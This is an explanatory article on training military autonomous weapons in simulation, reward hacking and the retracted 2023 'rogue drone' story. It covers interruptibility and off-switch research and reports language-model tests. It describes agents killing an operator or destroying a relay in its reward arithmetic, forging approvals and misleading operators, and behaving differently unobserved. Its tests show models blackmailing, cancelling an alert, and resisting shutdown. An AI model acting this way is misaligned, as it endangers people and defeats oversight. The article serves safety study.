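# Training and testing autonomous weapons in simulation, and the unintended strategies that rewards can produce

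## How military autonomous systems are trained and tested in simulation

US military policy defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. These weapons belong to a wider class of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that navigate, patrol, keep formation or evade threats without a person steering them. Armed forces develop the software for these machines largely in simulators, which are computer models of a vehicle and its surroundings. Some of the software learns its behaviour there, and engineers test it there before it controls a real vehicle.

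Autonomy does not require machine learning. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats autonomy as the delegation of a task to a machine, and artificial intelligence as one means of performing it. In its example, a ground vehicle interprets camera images with a trained network and plans a route with hand-written rules. Another program uses the output of both to control braking and steering. The Department adds that such a vehicle could work without any learned parts.

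Simulated fighter pilots have also traditionally followed hand-written rules. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) describes how programmers interview experienced pilots, model what the pilots know, and write the model as a decision tree or as a set of modes with conditions for switching between them. In one script for intercepting another aircraft, the software matches the other aircraft's speed and altitude while steering through a series of intermediate goals. An engineer can read these rules and trace why the aircraft turned left. But writing them is slow, some knowledge is lost between the interview and the code, and the resulting pilots behave predictably. These drawbacks have led to interest in software that learns.

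### One flight task, learned by trial and error

A small Norwegian experiment contains every element of the method. In *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)*, Strand, Gorton and colleagues (2023) describe a system they built at FFI, Norway's military research institute, to produce better computer-controlled aircraft for pilot training. Scripted opponents were known to be predictable, so trainees could exploit their moves instead of practising what the exercise was for.

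The task is formation flying. A lead aircraft flies straight at 5,000 metres, and a second aircraft, the wingman, has to reach and hold an assigned position relative to it. The *agent* is the software that controls the wingman. Once a second it receives four numbers: the course and speed of the assigned position, and the bearing and distance from the wingman to that position. It returns a desired course and speed. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In LEAD the policy is a small neural network, in effect a formula with about 450 numbers that are adjusted during learning.

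The *reward function* turns each second of flight into a score. Strand and colleagues used a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve of the distance *d* between the wingman and its assigned position, which in its usual form reads

r = exp(−k·d²), with k = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per square metre.

A wingman earns 1 point for each second it is exactly in position. At 250 metres from that position it earns about 0.97, at one kilometre about 0.61, and at three kilometres about 0.01. The program contains no instructions for flying in formation, so the agent has to learn it from the score alone.

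*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which an agent learns the actions that bring the most reward over time. "Over time" has an exact meaning here. Gorton and colleagues define the goal as the policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards:

π* = arg max E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here π* is the best policy, s the situation at each step, a the action the policy chooses, and R the reward function. E is the average over random factors, such as where the aircraft start. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the LEAD experiment, an automated search set it at 0.9467. At one step per second, a reward 13 seconds away counts about half as much as an immediate one, and a reward a minute away counts less than 4 per cent as much. Training with this value therefore does very little to favour policies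 that accept a loss now for a gain two minutes later.

Training runs in a loop. In each round, the agent flies 2,048 steps with its current policy. A second network estimates how much reward is still to come from each situation. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, compares what followed each action with that estimate and makes the actions that did better than expected more likely. It limits how much the policy can change in one update and adds a small bonus for variety so that the agent keeps trying different actions.

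The wingman earned no reward for roughly the first 250 updates. Its score then climbed until about update 2,200 and levelled off. By then it had flown 1,290 simulated hours, which took 4 hours and 18 minutes on one six-core computer. Strand and colleagues then ran the finished policy 9,000 times from random starting positions, and in 7,597 of those runs (84 per cent) the wingman came within 250 metres of its assigned position inside ten minutes. Some of the misses were probably due more to long starting distances than to bad flying. The agent could also follow a leader that made several turns, which it had not encountered in training. However, about half of the training runs produced agents that had apparently learned nothing, even with settings that had worked before.

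The shape of the reward strongly affects whether learning starts at all. A wingman that earned points only when in position would almost never earn any at first. Strand and colleagues therefore chose a curve without a cut-off, so that even a distant wingman scores slightly more for getting closer. Designers often also add intermediate rewards or penalties to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*.

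In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), US Air Force test pilot Gregory Search tried to train an agent to fly a simulated F-16 through a tunnel about 1.5 nautical miles long without touching the walls. He kept this goal but changed the reward function twice. The first version penalised distance from the centre line. The second gave points for passing markers along the tunnel, however far off centre the aircraft was, and the third made each marker worth more than the last, from 100 points up to 38,000. None of the agents trained this way reliably reached the end. A two-line classical controller did, by steering back towards the centre according to the size of the error and how fast it was changing. Search concluded that designers should pick the simplest reliable method that accomplishes the task, which is one reason to expect aircraft to keep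 using both learned and hand-written components.

### Why armed forces rely on simulators

The number of trials required is almost reason enough to train in simulation. LEAD's agent needed 1,290 flying hours to learn a two-dimensional exercise behind a leader that never turned, and half of the attempts failed. The automated search for good settings ran 200 trials of 30,000 steps each, which at one second per step adds about 1,700 hours. So much unproductive flying is practical in a simulator that runs 300 times faster than real time, but not in a squadron's aircraft.

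Real flights are also expensive and slow to arrange. DSIAC, a Defense Department information centre, says that autonomy is learned in simulation because real-world training is expensive, and that even in simulation, training for military platforms can take months or years. Search reports that flying AI pilots on the X-62A, a specially modified F-16, involved dozens of organisations, months of detailed planning and millions of dollars in flight time. The X-62A was the only aircraft of its kind, so every team with an algorithm to test had to share it. The project also drew on the staff and facilities of the Air Force's test pilot school.

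Simulation matters most for safety early in training, when a policy acts almost at random. LEAD's wingman and leader sometimes flew away from each other indefinitely, and the program ended the run and started another. Testers can also simulate collisions, failures and ambushes that no range officer would approve with real aircraft. Simulation also helps keep systems secret, since anyone with a view of the range can watch a live flight. The Department of Defense lists security, along with cost, schedule and safety, among the risks of live testing that simulation reduces, because simulated equipment keeps valuable hardware from being compromised.

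An air force can seldom obtain the aircraft it expects to fight, let alone their pilots, so it has to model them. Simulation can then provide an opponent for every exercise, but DSIAC acknowledges that modelling an adversary precisely is often impossible, so the simulated opponent is partly a guess.

Simulation also does not always keep its speed advantage when testing the finished product. The Department warns that decision software built to run in real time may behave less realistically when testers speed up the simulation, which removes much of the benefit of running thousands of scenarios. Its guidebook recommends using simulation to complement live testing, never to replace it, and lists overreliance on simulated results as a danger.

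### From software to live flight

Testing usually starts in cheap simulations and moves to more expensive tests in the real world. Search describes how testing for the X-62A flights began in simulation with software in the loop, then moved to hardware in the loop and computer-generated forces, and then to live flight.

In *software-in-the-loop* testing, the autonomy program runs on ordinary computers, and the aircraft, its sensors, the weather and the opponents are all simulated. Testers can vary the starting positions, the visibility or the enemy's tactics thousands of times to find the combinations that make the system fail. The Department advises them to use, where practical, the exact code that the real vehicle will carry, since a simplified copy may not have the same defects.

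In *hardware in the loop* testing, the code runs on the actual flight computer, while the simulator sends that computer artificial sensor signals and receives its commands. This exposes timing problems, such as a correct command that arrives too late. Some parts of flying tolerate less delay than others. In one search, a simple F-16 controller tolerated a wide range of settings in pitch but a much narrower range in roll, where the aircraft is less stable and needs corrections far more often.

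*Live-virtual-constructive testing* combines real and simulated elements in one scenario. Live elements are real equipment in a real place. Virtual elements are real people operating simulated equipment, such as a pilot in a cockpit simulator. In constructive elements, software simulates both the crew and the machine. The Department recommends starting with mostly constructive elements and replacing them with virtual and live ones as the system matures.

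The US Navy combined real and simulated aircraft in a demonstration on 11 December 2025 at the Point Mugu Sea Range in California. The Naval Air Systems Command's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) reports that two real BQM-177A aircraft flew under the control of Hivemind, autonomy software from Shield AI. A virtual F/A-18 fighter acted as mission lead and directed them to defend designated patrol areas. Two simulated adversaries then tried to enter those areas, and the BQM-177As responded. ASDNews (2026) describes the adversaries as constructive, so software flew them as well.

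The BQM-177A normally imitates a subsonic anti-ship cruise missile so that ships can practise their defences. The Navy's managers chose it as a stand-in for future combat drones because it costs little to buy and fly. The project began with an agreement in August 2024 to link simulated and live testing in a continuous feedback loop, according to NAVAIR's *Navy partners with Shield AI to enhance autonomy in naval aviation* (2024). NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A target* (2025) reports that the first two flights, on 5 August 2025, tested a layer of control software beneath Hivemind that translates high-level mission commands into flight control inputs. Captain Todd Keith, the programme manager, argued that mixing virtual and cheap live aircraft let the Navy evaluate missions at a fraction of the cost of a full live exercise, and before anyone had built the aircraft that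 would eventually fly them.

The December flight used real engines, airframes and data links against simulated enemy aircraft that posed no danger. Because a simulated aircraft reflects no radar and gives off no heat, the BQM-177As received information about their opponents only from the test system. The flight therefore did not test whether their sensors could find and identify a real intruder. NAVAIR also does not report the number of attempts, the success rate, or how much of Hivemind's behaviour came from learning and how much from rules. The demonstration is good evidence that the parts work together in the air, but it provides little evidence of how often the defence would succeed.

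Fully *live flight* removes the remaining simulated parts. The Department suggests working up to this in steps too, from physics models to small drones such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a fighter surrogate such as the X-62A, and finally to the operational aircraft. Each step exposes the software to more of what the models left out, but a failure could also cause greater losses.

### Two uses of a simulator, and two faults

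A simulator used for training has to run fast. FFI's engineers left gravity and air pressure out of LEAD's own flight model and limited acceleration and turning rate instead, a reasonable simplification when an agent has to fly 1,290 simulated hours in a short time. A simulator used for test evidence has to be realistic, because someone will use the results to decide whether a weapon is safe to use. US policy requires officials to verify, validate and accredit a simulator for each specific use, and the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.102* (2024) sets procedures for simulators that support operational and live-fire tests. The Department's guidebook also recommends independent, government-owned simulators, separate from the developer's goals.

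FFI designed LEAD so that another simulator could replace its own, hoping that agents exposed to several simulators would depend less on the quirks of any one. When Strand and colleagues published, they had used the connection to another simulator only to display flights and had not yet validated the flight model. The 84 per cent success rate therefore measures performance in the simulator where the agent trained.

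A policy can score highly despite two distinct faults. One is *specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, in which a flawed reward lets the policy score well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. LEAD's formula, for instance, counts only the distance to the assigned position. It has no term for fuel or for the gap between the wingman and the lead aircraft, so a policy would lose no points for reaching its position by cutting directly in front of the lead aircraft, though Strand and colleagues report no such behavior. The trainee pilots who beat scripted opponents by learning their habits did something similar, since they won without learning what the exercise was meant to teach.

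*Simulator exploitation* means scoring well by using an error or omission in the simulator, in a way that would not work in the real world. It can happen even when the reward is sensible. If LEAD's limit on turning rate were more generous than a real airframe allows, tight turns would bring the wingman into position sooner and earn more points. The agent would learn to make them, and nothing in training would show that they were impossible. Training reinforces whatever behavior scores well, and LEAD's agent had many chances to find such an error because it made more than four million decisions in the process.

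Both differ from the broader *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and on real equipment. A policy can perform worse on real equipment without exploiting anything. DSIAC's example is a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast, where almost everything it observes looks different.

The faults also call for different remedies. A policy that depends on impossible turns will fail in a real aircraft, so live flight can expose simulator exploitation, and a more accurate simulator can prevent it. Neither helps much against a wrong reward, because a manoeuvre that games the reward may work just as well in real flight. Someone has to notice that the behaviour is unwanted and change the reward. Testers can miss this fault if they measure success by the training reward, and they can miss simulator exploitation if they test in the training simulator.

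## The 2023 "rogue drone" story and the incentive it describes

In May 2023 a US Air Force officer described a simulated drone that killed its own operator to score more points. Within days of the story spreading, he said that no such simulation had taken place. People still repeat the story as a test result. It deserves attention because the incentive it describes is simple enough to write down, and researchers had already studied similar incentives for years.

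### What Hamilton said, and what he took back

Colonel Tucker Hamilton was the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations and led the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, a centre for testing drones and autonomy. He was one of almost 70 speakers at a summit on future air combat that the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body, held in London on 23–24 May 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater, two of the Society's editors, summarised his talk in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*.

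In their account, the drone's mission was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human gave the final go or no-go. Training had rewarded the drone for destroying sites. When the operator refused permission for a strike, the drone lost the points it would have earned, so it attacked the operator. Hamilton said it did this because the human "was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". The trainers then taught the system that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

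*Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) reports that the Guardian ran the story on 1 June and that news outlets around the world followed. The Air Force denied it almost at once. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) quotes its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, who said that the Department of the Air Force had conducted no such simulations and that Hamilton's comments "were taken out of context". On 2 June the Society added a notice to its web page in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and said that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military.

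The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator Was A "Thought Experiment"* quotes more of the correction, in which Hamilton said that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation. He stood by the point of the story, saying "we've never run that experiment, nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible.

Stefanek's explanation fits the published quotations less well than Hamilton's own. Hamilton had told the story in the first person plural, saying things like "we trained the system", and more context would hardly have changed what that meant. But Stefanek and Hamilton agree on the important point that no simulation took place.

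Outsiders cannot prove that no such simulation took place. Full Fact could not verify every simulation that the Air Force and its partners may have run, or find out where the thought experiment came from. The War Zone questioned whether a spokesperson at headquarters would know about an obscure, entirely virtual test at Eglin. Hamilton's retraction removes most of that doubt, because he held a command at Eglin and ran the Air Force's AI testing. No document, recording or second witness supports the original version. The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the claim false on 5 June in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed operator* (Tuquero, 2023).

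Wood, a philosopher who works on the ethics of war, accepts that the event never happened and argues that very little would follow if it had. Testers look for this sort of behaviour, he says. A drone that fired on its operator would fail the review that US policy requires, and engineers would then have to fix it or manage the remaining risk. He worries more that if every reported failure brings calls to cancel the project, developers will have a reason to stop reporting failures.

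Wood's example is a flight of six F-22 fighters that lost navigation, fuel systems and some communications when they crossed the international date line in February 2007. The aircraft got home and engineers soon fixed the software. He suggests that a manufacturer afraid of bad publicity might have kept quiet about such a fault and kept its aircraft away from the date line.

This is a good argument for openness about test failures, but it is less convincing as reassurance, because a test finds only what the simulator can represent. If the simulation gave a drone no way to harm its operator, passing the test would not show that the operator was safe from it in the real world. Wood also answers critics who wanted international law to guarantee meaningful human control, arguing that the drone in the story was under human control because the operator could stop its attacks. The critics have the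 stronger argument, because an operator whom the drone can remove has control only while the drone has no reason to remove him.

### When removing the operator pays

Whether the drone has such a reason depends on a few numbers. Suppose it meets *n* targets worth *r* points each, and the operator vetoes a share *v* of them. Removing the operator costs *c* points' worth of time and ammunition, and the designers subtract a further penalty *P* for doing it. The two courses of action then earn:

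obeying: r·n·(1 − v)

removing the operator first: r·n − c − P

Removal earns more when

r·n·v > c + P.

The left side is the value of the vetoed targets, and the right side is the number of points lost in getting them back. Suppose there are ten targets worth 1 point each, three are vetoed, and removal deducts 1 point. Obeying then earns 7 points and removal earns 9. Adding a penalty of 20 lowers the score for removal to −11, far below the score for obeying.

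The penalty applies only to killing the operator, however, and not to other ways of stopping the vetoes. If destroying the communication tower also subtracts 1 point and carries no further penalty, it earns 9 points, just as killing the operator did before. The second half of Hamilton's story therefore follows from the same arithmetic as the first.

A fixed penalty can also become too small as the number of targets grows. With ten targets, any penalty above 2 makes obeying score higher than killing the operator. With a hundred targets and the same share of vetoes, obeying earns 70 and killing the operator earns 79, even after the penalty of 20. A designer who tuned the penalty on short missions and then trained on long ones could bring the incentive back without changing the reward function.

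The drone loses 1 point as soon as it removes the operator, but it gains the extra points only as it reaches targets that the operator would have vetoed. With three targets left, the expected gain is 0.9 points, so removal is worthwhile only while at least four remain. Discounting reduces the gain further. At the Norwegian wingman's discount factor, three vetoed targets more than a minute away would add less than 0.12 points in total, and the drone would have no reason to attack anyone. Designers of long missions have good reasons to choose a factor closer to 1, but doing so strengthens the incentive to remove the operator.

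### A veto is different from an approval

All of these sums assume that the drone can attack and score without approval, as long as it has not heard "no". They also assume that a "no" either blocks the weapon or makes the strike score nothing. Otherwise the drone could ignore the operator and collect all 10 points without attacking anyone on its own side. So the story needs a rather odd combination of rules, in which the drone cannot score by defying an order to hold fire but can score if a dead radio link keeps the order from arriving.

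Deducting points for defying a veto does not help either. Once the drone has killed the operator or destroyed the tower, it receives no vetoes to defy, so it loses no points.

If a strike scores only after an explicit "yes", a drone that kills its operator can't receive another "yes", so it earns nothing from its targets and still loses 1 point for the attack. Destroying the tower has the same result. The operator and the radio link are now worth protecting, because all 7 points depend on them.

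| Course of action | Veto allowed, no penalty | Veto allowed, penalty of 20 for killing the operator | Approval required, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the operator | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Kill the operator | 9 | −11 | −1 |
| Destroy the tower | 9 | 9 | −1 |

It is unclear from Hamilton's words which rule he had in mind. Robinson and Bridgewater write that the human gave the final go or no-go, and they quote Hamilton describing an operator who says yes to some strikes and no to others. That sounds like required approval, under which the drone would gain nothing by attacking the operator. On the day of the correction, The War Zone asked whether a system that needed human input before any lethal strike had somehow been free to rewrite its own limits. The attack on the operator was also a lethal strike, so it too would have needed approval, which presumably nobody gave.

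Where the designers put the approval rule also matters. A rule in the reward function affects what the agent learns, but one in the weapon's release mechanism limits what the agent can do, whatever it has learned. The War Zone asked why anyone would merely deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could rule the attack out, for instance with a geofence, a boundary that the software will not let the drone cross or fire into. A large enough reward will outweigh a penalty, as in the mission with a hundred targets, but it cannot override a block. However, a block protects only the places its designers thought of, so a geofence around the operator's cabin would not protect a tower on the next hill.

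Even when approval is required, an agent that can send itself a false "yes" for a 1-point penalty still gains 9 points overall. Secure authentication can prevent this forgery, but the agent could still mislead the operator through the pictures it sends. The operator relies on what the drone transmits, so an agent that can choose its camera angles may score better when doubtful targets look like clear ones. Training would then reinforce whichever angles brought the most approvals.

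### What the simulator would have to contain

An incentive has no effect on training unless the agent can act on it. The simulator would have to give the operator a location, let a weapon destroy the operator, and stop the vetoes when that happened. The Norwegian formation-flying exercise had no operator. If a program simply generates vetoes at random, the drone can't prevent them. Someone would have had to build the operator, the tower and the connection between them, which is a lot of work for a feature that mainly makes this failure possible.

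For the drone to learn this by trial and error, it would also have to attack the operator by chance, early enough in a mission and often enough in training for the extra points to make the attack more likely next time. Hamilton spoke of the system "realising" that the operator was in its way, but this kind of learning doesn't require such insight. To attack, the drone would have to turn away from its targets, find the operator and fire, and none of these steps earns anything by itself. Search's F-16 agents did not reliably get through their tunnel even with markers to reward them along the way.

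The accident is more likely if the range is short, if the drone's own base lies among the targets, or if the designer rewards every weapon release to speed up learning. Software that plans ahead with a model of its surroundings could arrive at the same strategy without the accident. So could a language model trained on text that explains what radio towers are for, which is partly why researchers have run tests on language-model agents.

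### Learning that leaves interruptions out of account

Computer scientists had worked on a general form of this problem well before Hamilton's talk. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how a person could repeatedly stop a learning machine without teaching it to avoid being stopped. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The shutdowns reduce the average reward for a trip outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Nobody intended the shutdowns to teach it this, but the robot learns from them as it does from everything else that happens in the warehouse.

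Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. While the interruption lasts, a second policy, such as "stop moving", replaces the agent's normal one:

INT(π) = θ·I·π_INT + (1 − θ·I)·π

Here π is the agent's own policy, π_INT is the policy that takes over during an interruption, I is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the present situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the agent then complies. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, its own policy converges on the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. θ has to start below 1 and rise towards 1 as the agent learns, because an agent that always stopped at the same point would never find out what lay beyond it.

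Whether an agent has this property depends on a small detail of how it learns. Many algorithms keep an estimate, Q, of the reward that will follow from each action in each situation, and after every step they move the estimate towards a target. For two standard algorithms, the targets are:

Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q of any action available next)

Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q of the action the agent actually takes next)

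Suppose a drone lines up on a missile site and the operator overrides it. Sarsa uses the action that followed, holding fire, so it lowers its estimate of the value of lining up. Q-learning uses the best available action, firing, so the override does not change its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not.

They show the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a small example. An agent can stay put for 0.9 points a step, or follow a route that earns 1 point a step but passes through a place where people can interrupt it. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8 and the route is worth 2 without interruptions. If people interrupt the agent there at least half the time, the route is worth no more than 1.75. Unlike Q-learning, Sarsa learns to avoid the place where people can interrupt it. A small change makes Sarsa safe as well.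 When a person interrupts, the algorithm updates its estimate with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the person imposed.

A Q-learning drone whose operator only overrides its actions would therefore see no benefit in killing him. Its estimates already assume that nobody will interfere, so the attack would only reduce its reward by *c*. But the proof requires conditions that would be hard to meet with a combat drone. There must be a finite number of situations, the agent must be able to get from any one of them to any other, and it must try every action in every situation infinitely often. A drone cannot bring back a dead operator, though a simulator can by restarting the mission. The guarantee also applies only to the result of unlimited learning, not to the agent's behavior along the way.

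The proof also does not cover every method. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether algorithms that adjust the policy directly can easily be made safe. One of these is proximal policy optimisation, which was used to train the Norwegian wingman. Formations of drones add another difficulty because interrupting one learner can alter what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this case.

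Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is correct and ask only how to keep interruptions from distorting it. Of their assumptions, this one fits Hamilton's story worst. In the story, the operator presumably says no because he knows something the reward function leaves out, perhaps that civilians are beside the launcher. An agent that learns as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to kill the operator, but it also learns nothing from his refusals. If the link fails for ordinary reasons, the agent will fire at the next such target.

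### A machine that is unsure what people want

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design that gives a machine a positive reason to accept a veto. Their model has one robot, one human and one decision. The robot can act at once, bypassing the human; announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The action is worth *U* to the human. She knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot's objective is to do well by her standards.

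Suppose the robot is a drone that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a strike being worth +1 and 0.3 to its being worth −2. Striking at once has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. If the drone waits, a rational human allows the good strike and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.7. The veto is useful to the drone because it carries information the drone lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad.

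The advantage disappears when the robot is certain of an action's value. A drone that is certain every strike is worth exactly +1 can learn nothing from the human. If she wrongly vetoes one strike in ten, waiting is worth 0.9 and striking at once is worth 1. Hamilton's drone is in this position because its reward function assigns a fixed number of points to each missile site. A veto can only lower its score, as a jammed missile would.

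An uncertain machine can put up with a surprising amount of human error. In the example with +1 and −2, waiting remains the best choice as long as the human makes the wrong decision less than about 46 per cent of the time. For a robot whose uncertainty follows a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a formula for the incentive to wait:

Δ = σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C)

σ² measures the robot's uncertainty and μ is its best estimate of the action's value. E[π′] measures how strongly the human's permission depends on whether the action is actually good. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The robot defers when Δ is positive, which means that uncertainty and a perceptive human favour deference, while confidence and erratic vetoes work against it. Their example on the other side is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer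 its passenger an off switch.

This argument assumes that the machine is built to serve the human's interests without fully knowing what they are. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents are not built this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that when an agent cannot learn more about its reward, uncertainty about the reward does not affect its behaviour, because the agent can use the average. The designer would have to make the machine treat the operator's decisions as evidence about what a strike is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models this information gap with a move by "Nature" that draws the action's value before play begins.

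Too much uncertainty makes a drone less useful, because it cannot propose sensible strikes if it has no idea which are worthwhile. The model also covers a single decision, with the human as the only source of information. If the robot could learn whether an action is worthwhile in some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out and then decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this exception. It is a problem for applying the model to drones, which carry sensors and can fly round for a second look.

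### The closest experiment

The proofs describe ideal learners. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) at DeepMind, an AI laboratory, trained two real algorithms on a small test of the same problem. A gridworld is a board of square cells on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Here the agent has to walk down a narrow corridor to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point with every step. One cell in the corridor interrupts the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends, after 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the board switches the interruption off, but pressing it requires a longer walk.

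The reasoning used for the drone also favors pressing the button. An interrupted agent finishes with −100, while an uninterrupted one earns 50 minus the number of steps it takes, and pressing the button adds only the steps of the detour. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that would ignore the button. They ran each algorithm 20 times for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because training was unstable.

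An algorithm called A2C learned to press the button, but one called Rainbow did not, although both had the same reward. The incentive alone therefore does not determine what an agent learns. Rainbow descends from Q-learning, and Orseau and Armstrong's proof predicts its indifference. A2C learns from the results of the actions it actually takes, as does the algorithm behind the Norwegian wingman.

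Rainbow's good behaviour depended on which action the program recorded during an interruption. The agent would try to move left towards the goal, but the environment would make it move up into a wall instead. Leike and colleagues had to alter their program so that it recorded "up", the move that took place. If it had recorded "left", the agent would have learned that moving left often fails at that spot, which would have given it a reason to press the button. A drone's software would also need to record the action that took place. If the training log records "fired" when the operator has blocked the shot, the algorithm will learn that firing often fails when the operator is around.

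Another test in the same paper is relevant to the communication tower. The agent can take a shortcut to the goal, but it loses 30 points for doing so if a supervisor is present. The supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can tell which ones. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away, so Rainbow behaved differently when unobserved even though it was safe to interrupt. A drone whose penalties depend on a working radio link would be learning under similar conditions.

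Leike and colleagues suggest that an agent might instead learn its reward from human feedback, and learn from it that disabling any means of interruption is bad. An agent that learned this about operators would have to apply it to towers too, and to anything else the designers had not listed. Leike and colleagues proposed this as a research direction and did not test it.

Nobody appears to have published a version of Hamilton's scenario, with missile sites, an operator who can veto strikes and a tower that carries the orders. A simple version would be easy to build on a grid like DeepMind's, with the operator and the tower as objects the agent can destroy. Experimenters could switch between vetoes and required approval, change the penalty, and compare algorithms. Hamilton said that the Air Force did not need to run the experiment to know that the outcome was plausible. The arithmetic supports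 that claim, but it doesn't show how often training would produce the attack or which algorithms would learn it. The two algorithms tested in the gridworld gave opposite results.

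## Experiments in which AI agents removed an obstacle

The closest real evidence for the behaviour in Hamilton's story comes from language models, and none of it involves a weapon. A *language model* is a network trained on a very large collection of text to continue whatever text it is given. Developers then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks. It becomes an agent when they connect it to tools. The model writes a command, another program runs it, and the model receives the result as more text.

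The Norwegian wingman had to find useful actions by trial and error. A language model has processed many descriptions of supervisors, passwords and off switches before a test begins, so it can plan a way past an obstacle on its first attempt, without having been rewarded for that plan in training.

### Blackmail and a cancelled alarm

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this with a fictional office. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave a model access to a company's email and a harmless business goal. According to the philosopher Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Claude learned from the emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

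Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. No model blackmailed anyone in a control condition with no assigned goal and no threat of replacement, so the compromising emails alone were not enough to lead to blackmail. For some models, a clash between their goal and the company's plans was enough, even without a threat to replace them.

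Another scenario is closer to the drone story. The executive who plans to replace the model is trapped in a server room where the heat and lack of oxygen will kill him, and the model can cancel the automatic alert sent to the emergency services. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs when they faced replacement and also had a goal that conflicted with the executive's. The designers had set up the scenario so that one command would lead to his death, so the models did not have to search for him or attack him, as Hamilton's drone would have.

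Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that this set-up was extremely contrived. They had given the model a motive and a means for blackmail and removed most of the harmless alternatives. The 96 per cent figure therefore measures how often the model takes a harmful route when that route is the obvious one, not how often a model would blackmail somebody in a real office. The result is still useful for judging software that will meet situations its designers did not plan for.

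A related objection is that the model was playing a role. An inbox that reveals both an affair and a five o'clock deadline resembles the plot of a story, and a model trained on stories might simply continue it. Lynch and colleagues examined this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test.

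If Claude had been performing for the testers, the difference should have gone the other way. But the researchers grouped the runs by what the model wrote instead of assigning them to groups, so something else in a run could have produced both the remark and the blackmail. What a model writes about its situation also may not reflect what drives its choice. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that a model that recognises a test may look safer in it than it is.

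Lynch and colleagues also tried plain prohibitions, such as an instruction not to jeopardise human safety. These reduced the harmful behaviour without ending it.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Thorstad recounts a test with a simpler scenario, run by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems, and the models ran a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the models received a warning that the next use of the command would trigger a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

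Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had orders to complete a task and nothing suggested that the shutdown was more than an interruption. When Schlatter and colleagues told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to zero in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the current task, the rate was 67 per cent. It dropped to 2 per cent when they told the model that shutdown took priority over all other instructions.

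Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, argued in 2025 that the models had resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear. When the researchers told three models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down so that it could be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. The second result is strong evidence against self-preservation, because a model trying to protect itself should have resisted more after learning that the shutdown was permanent.

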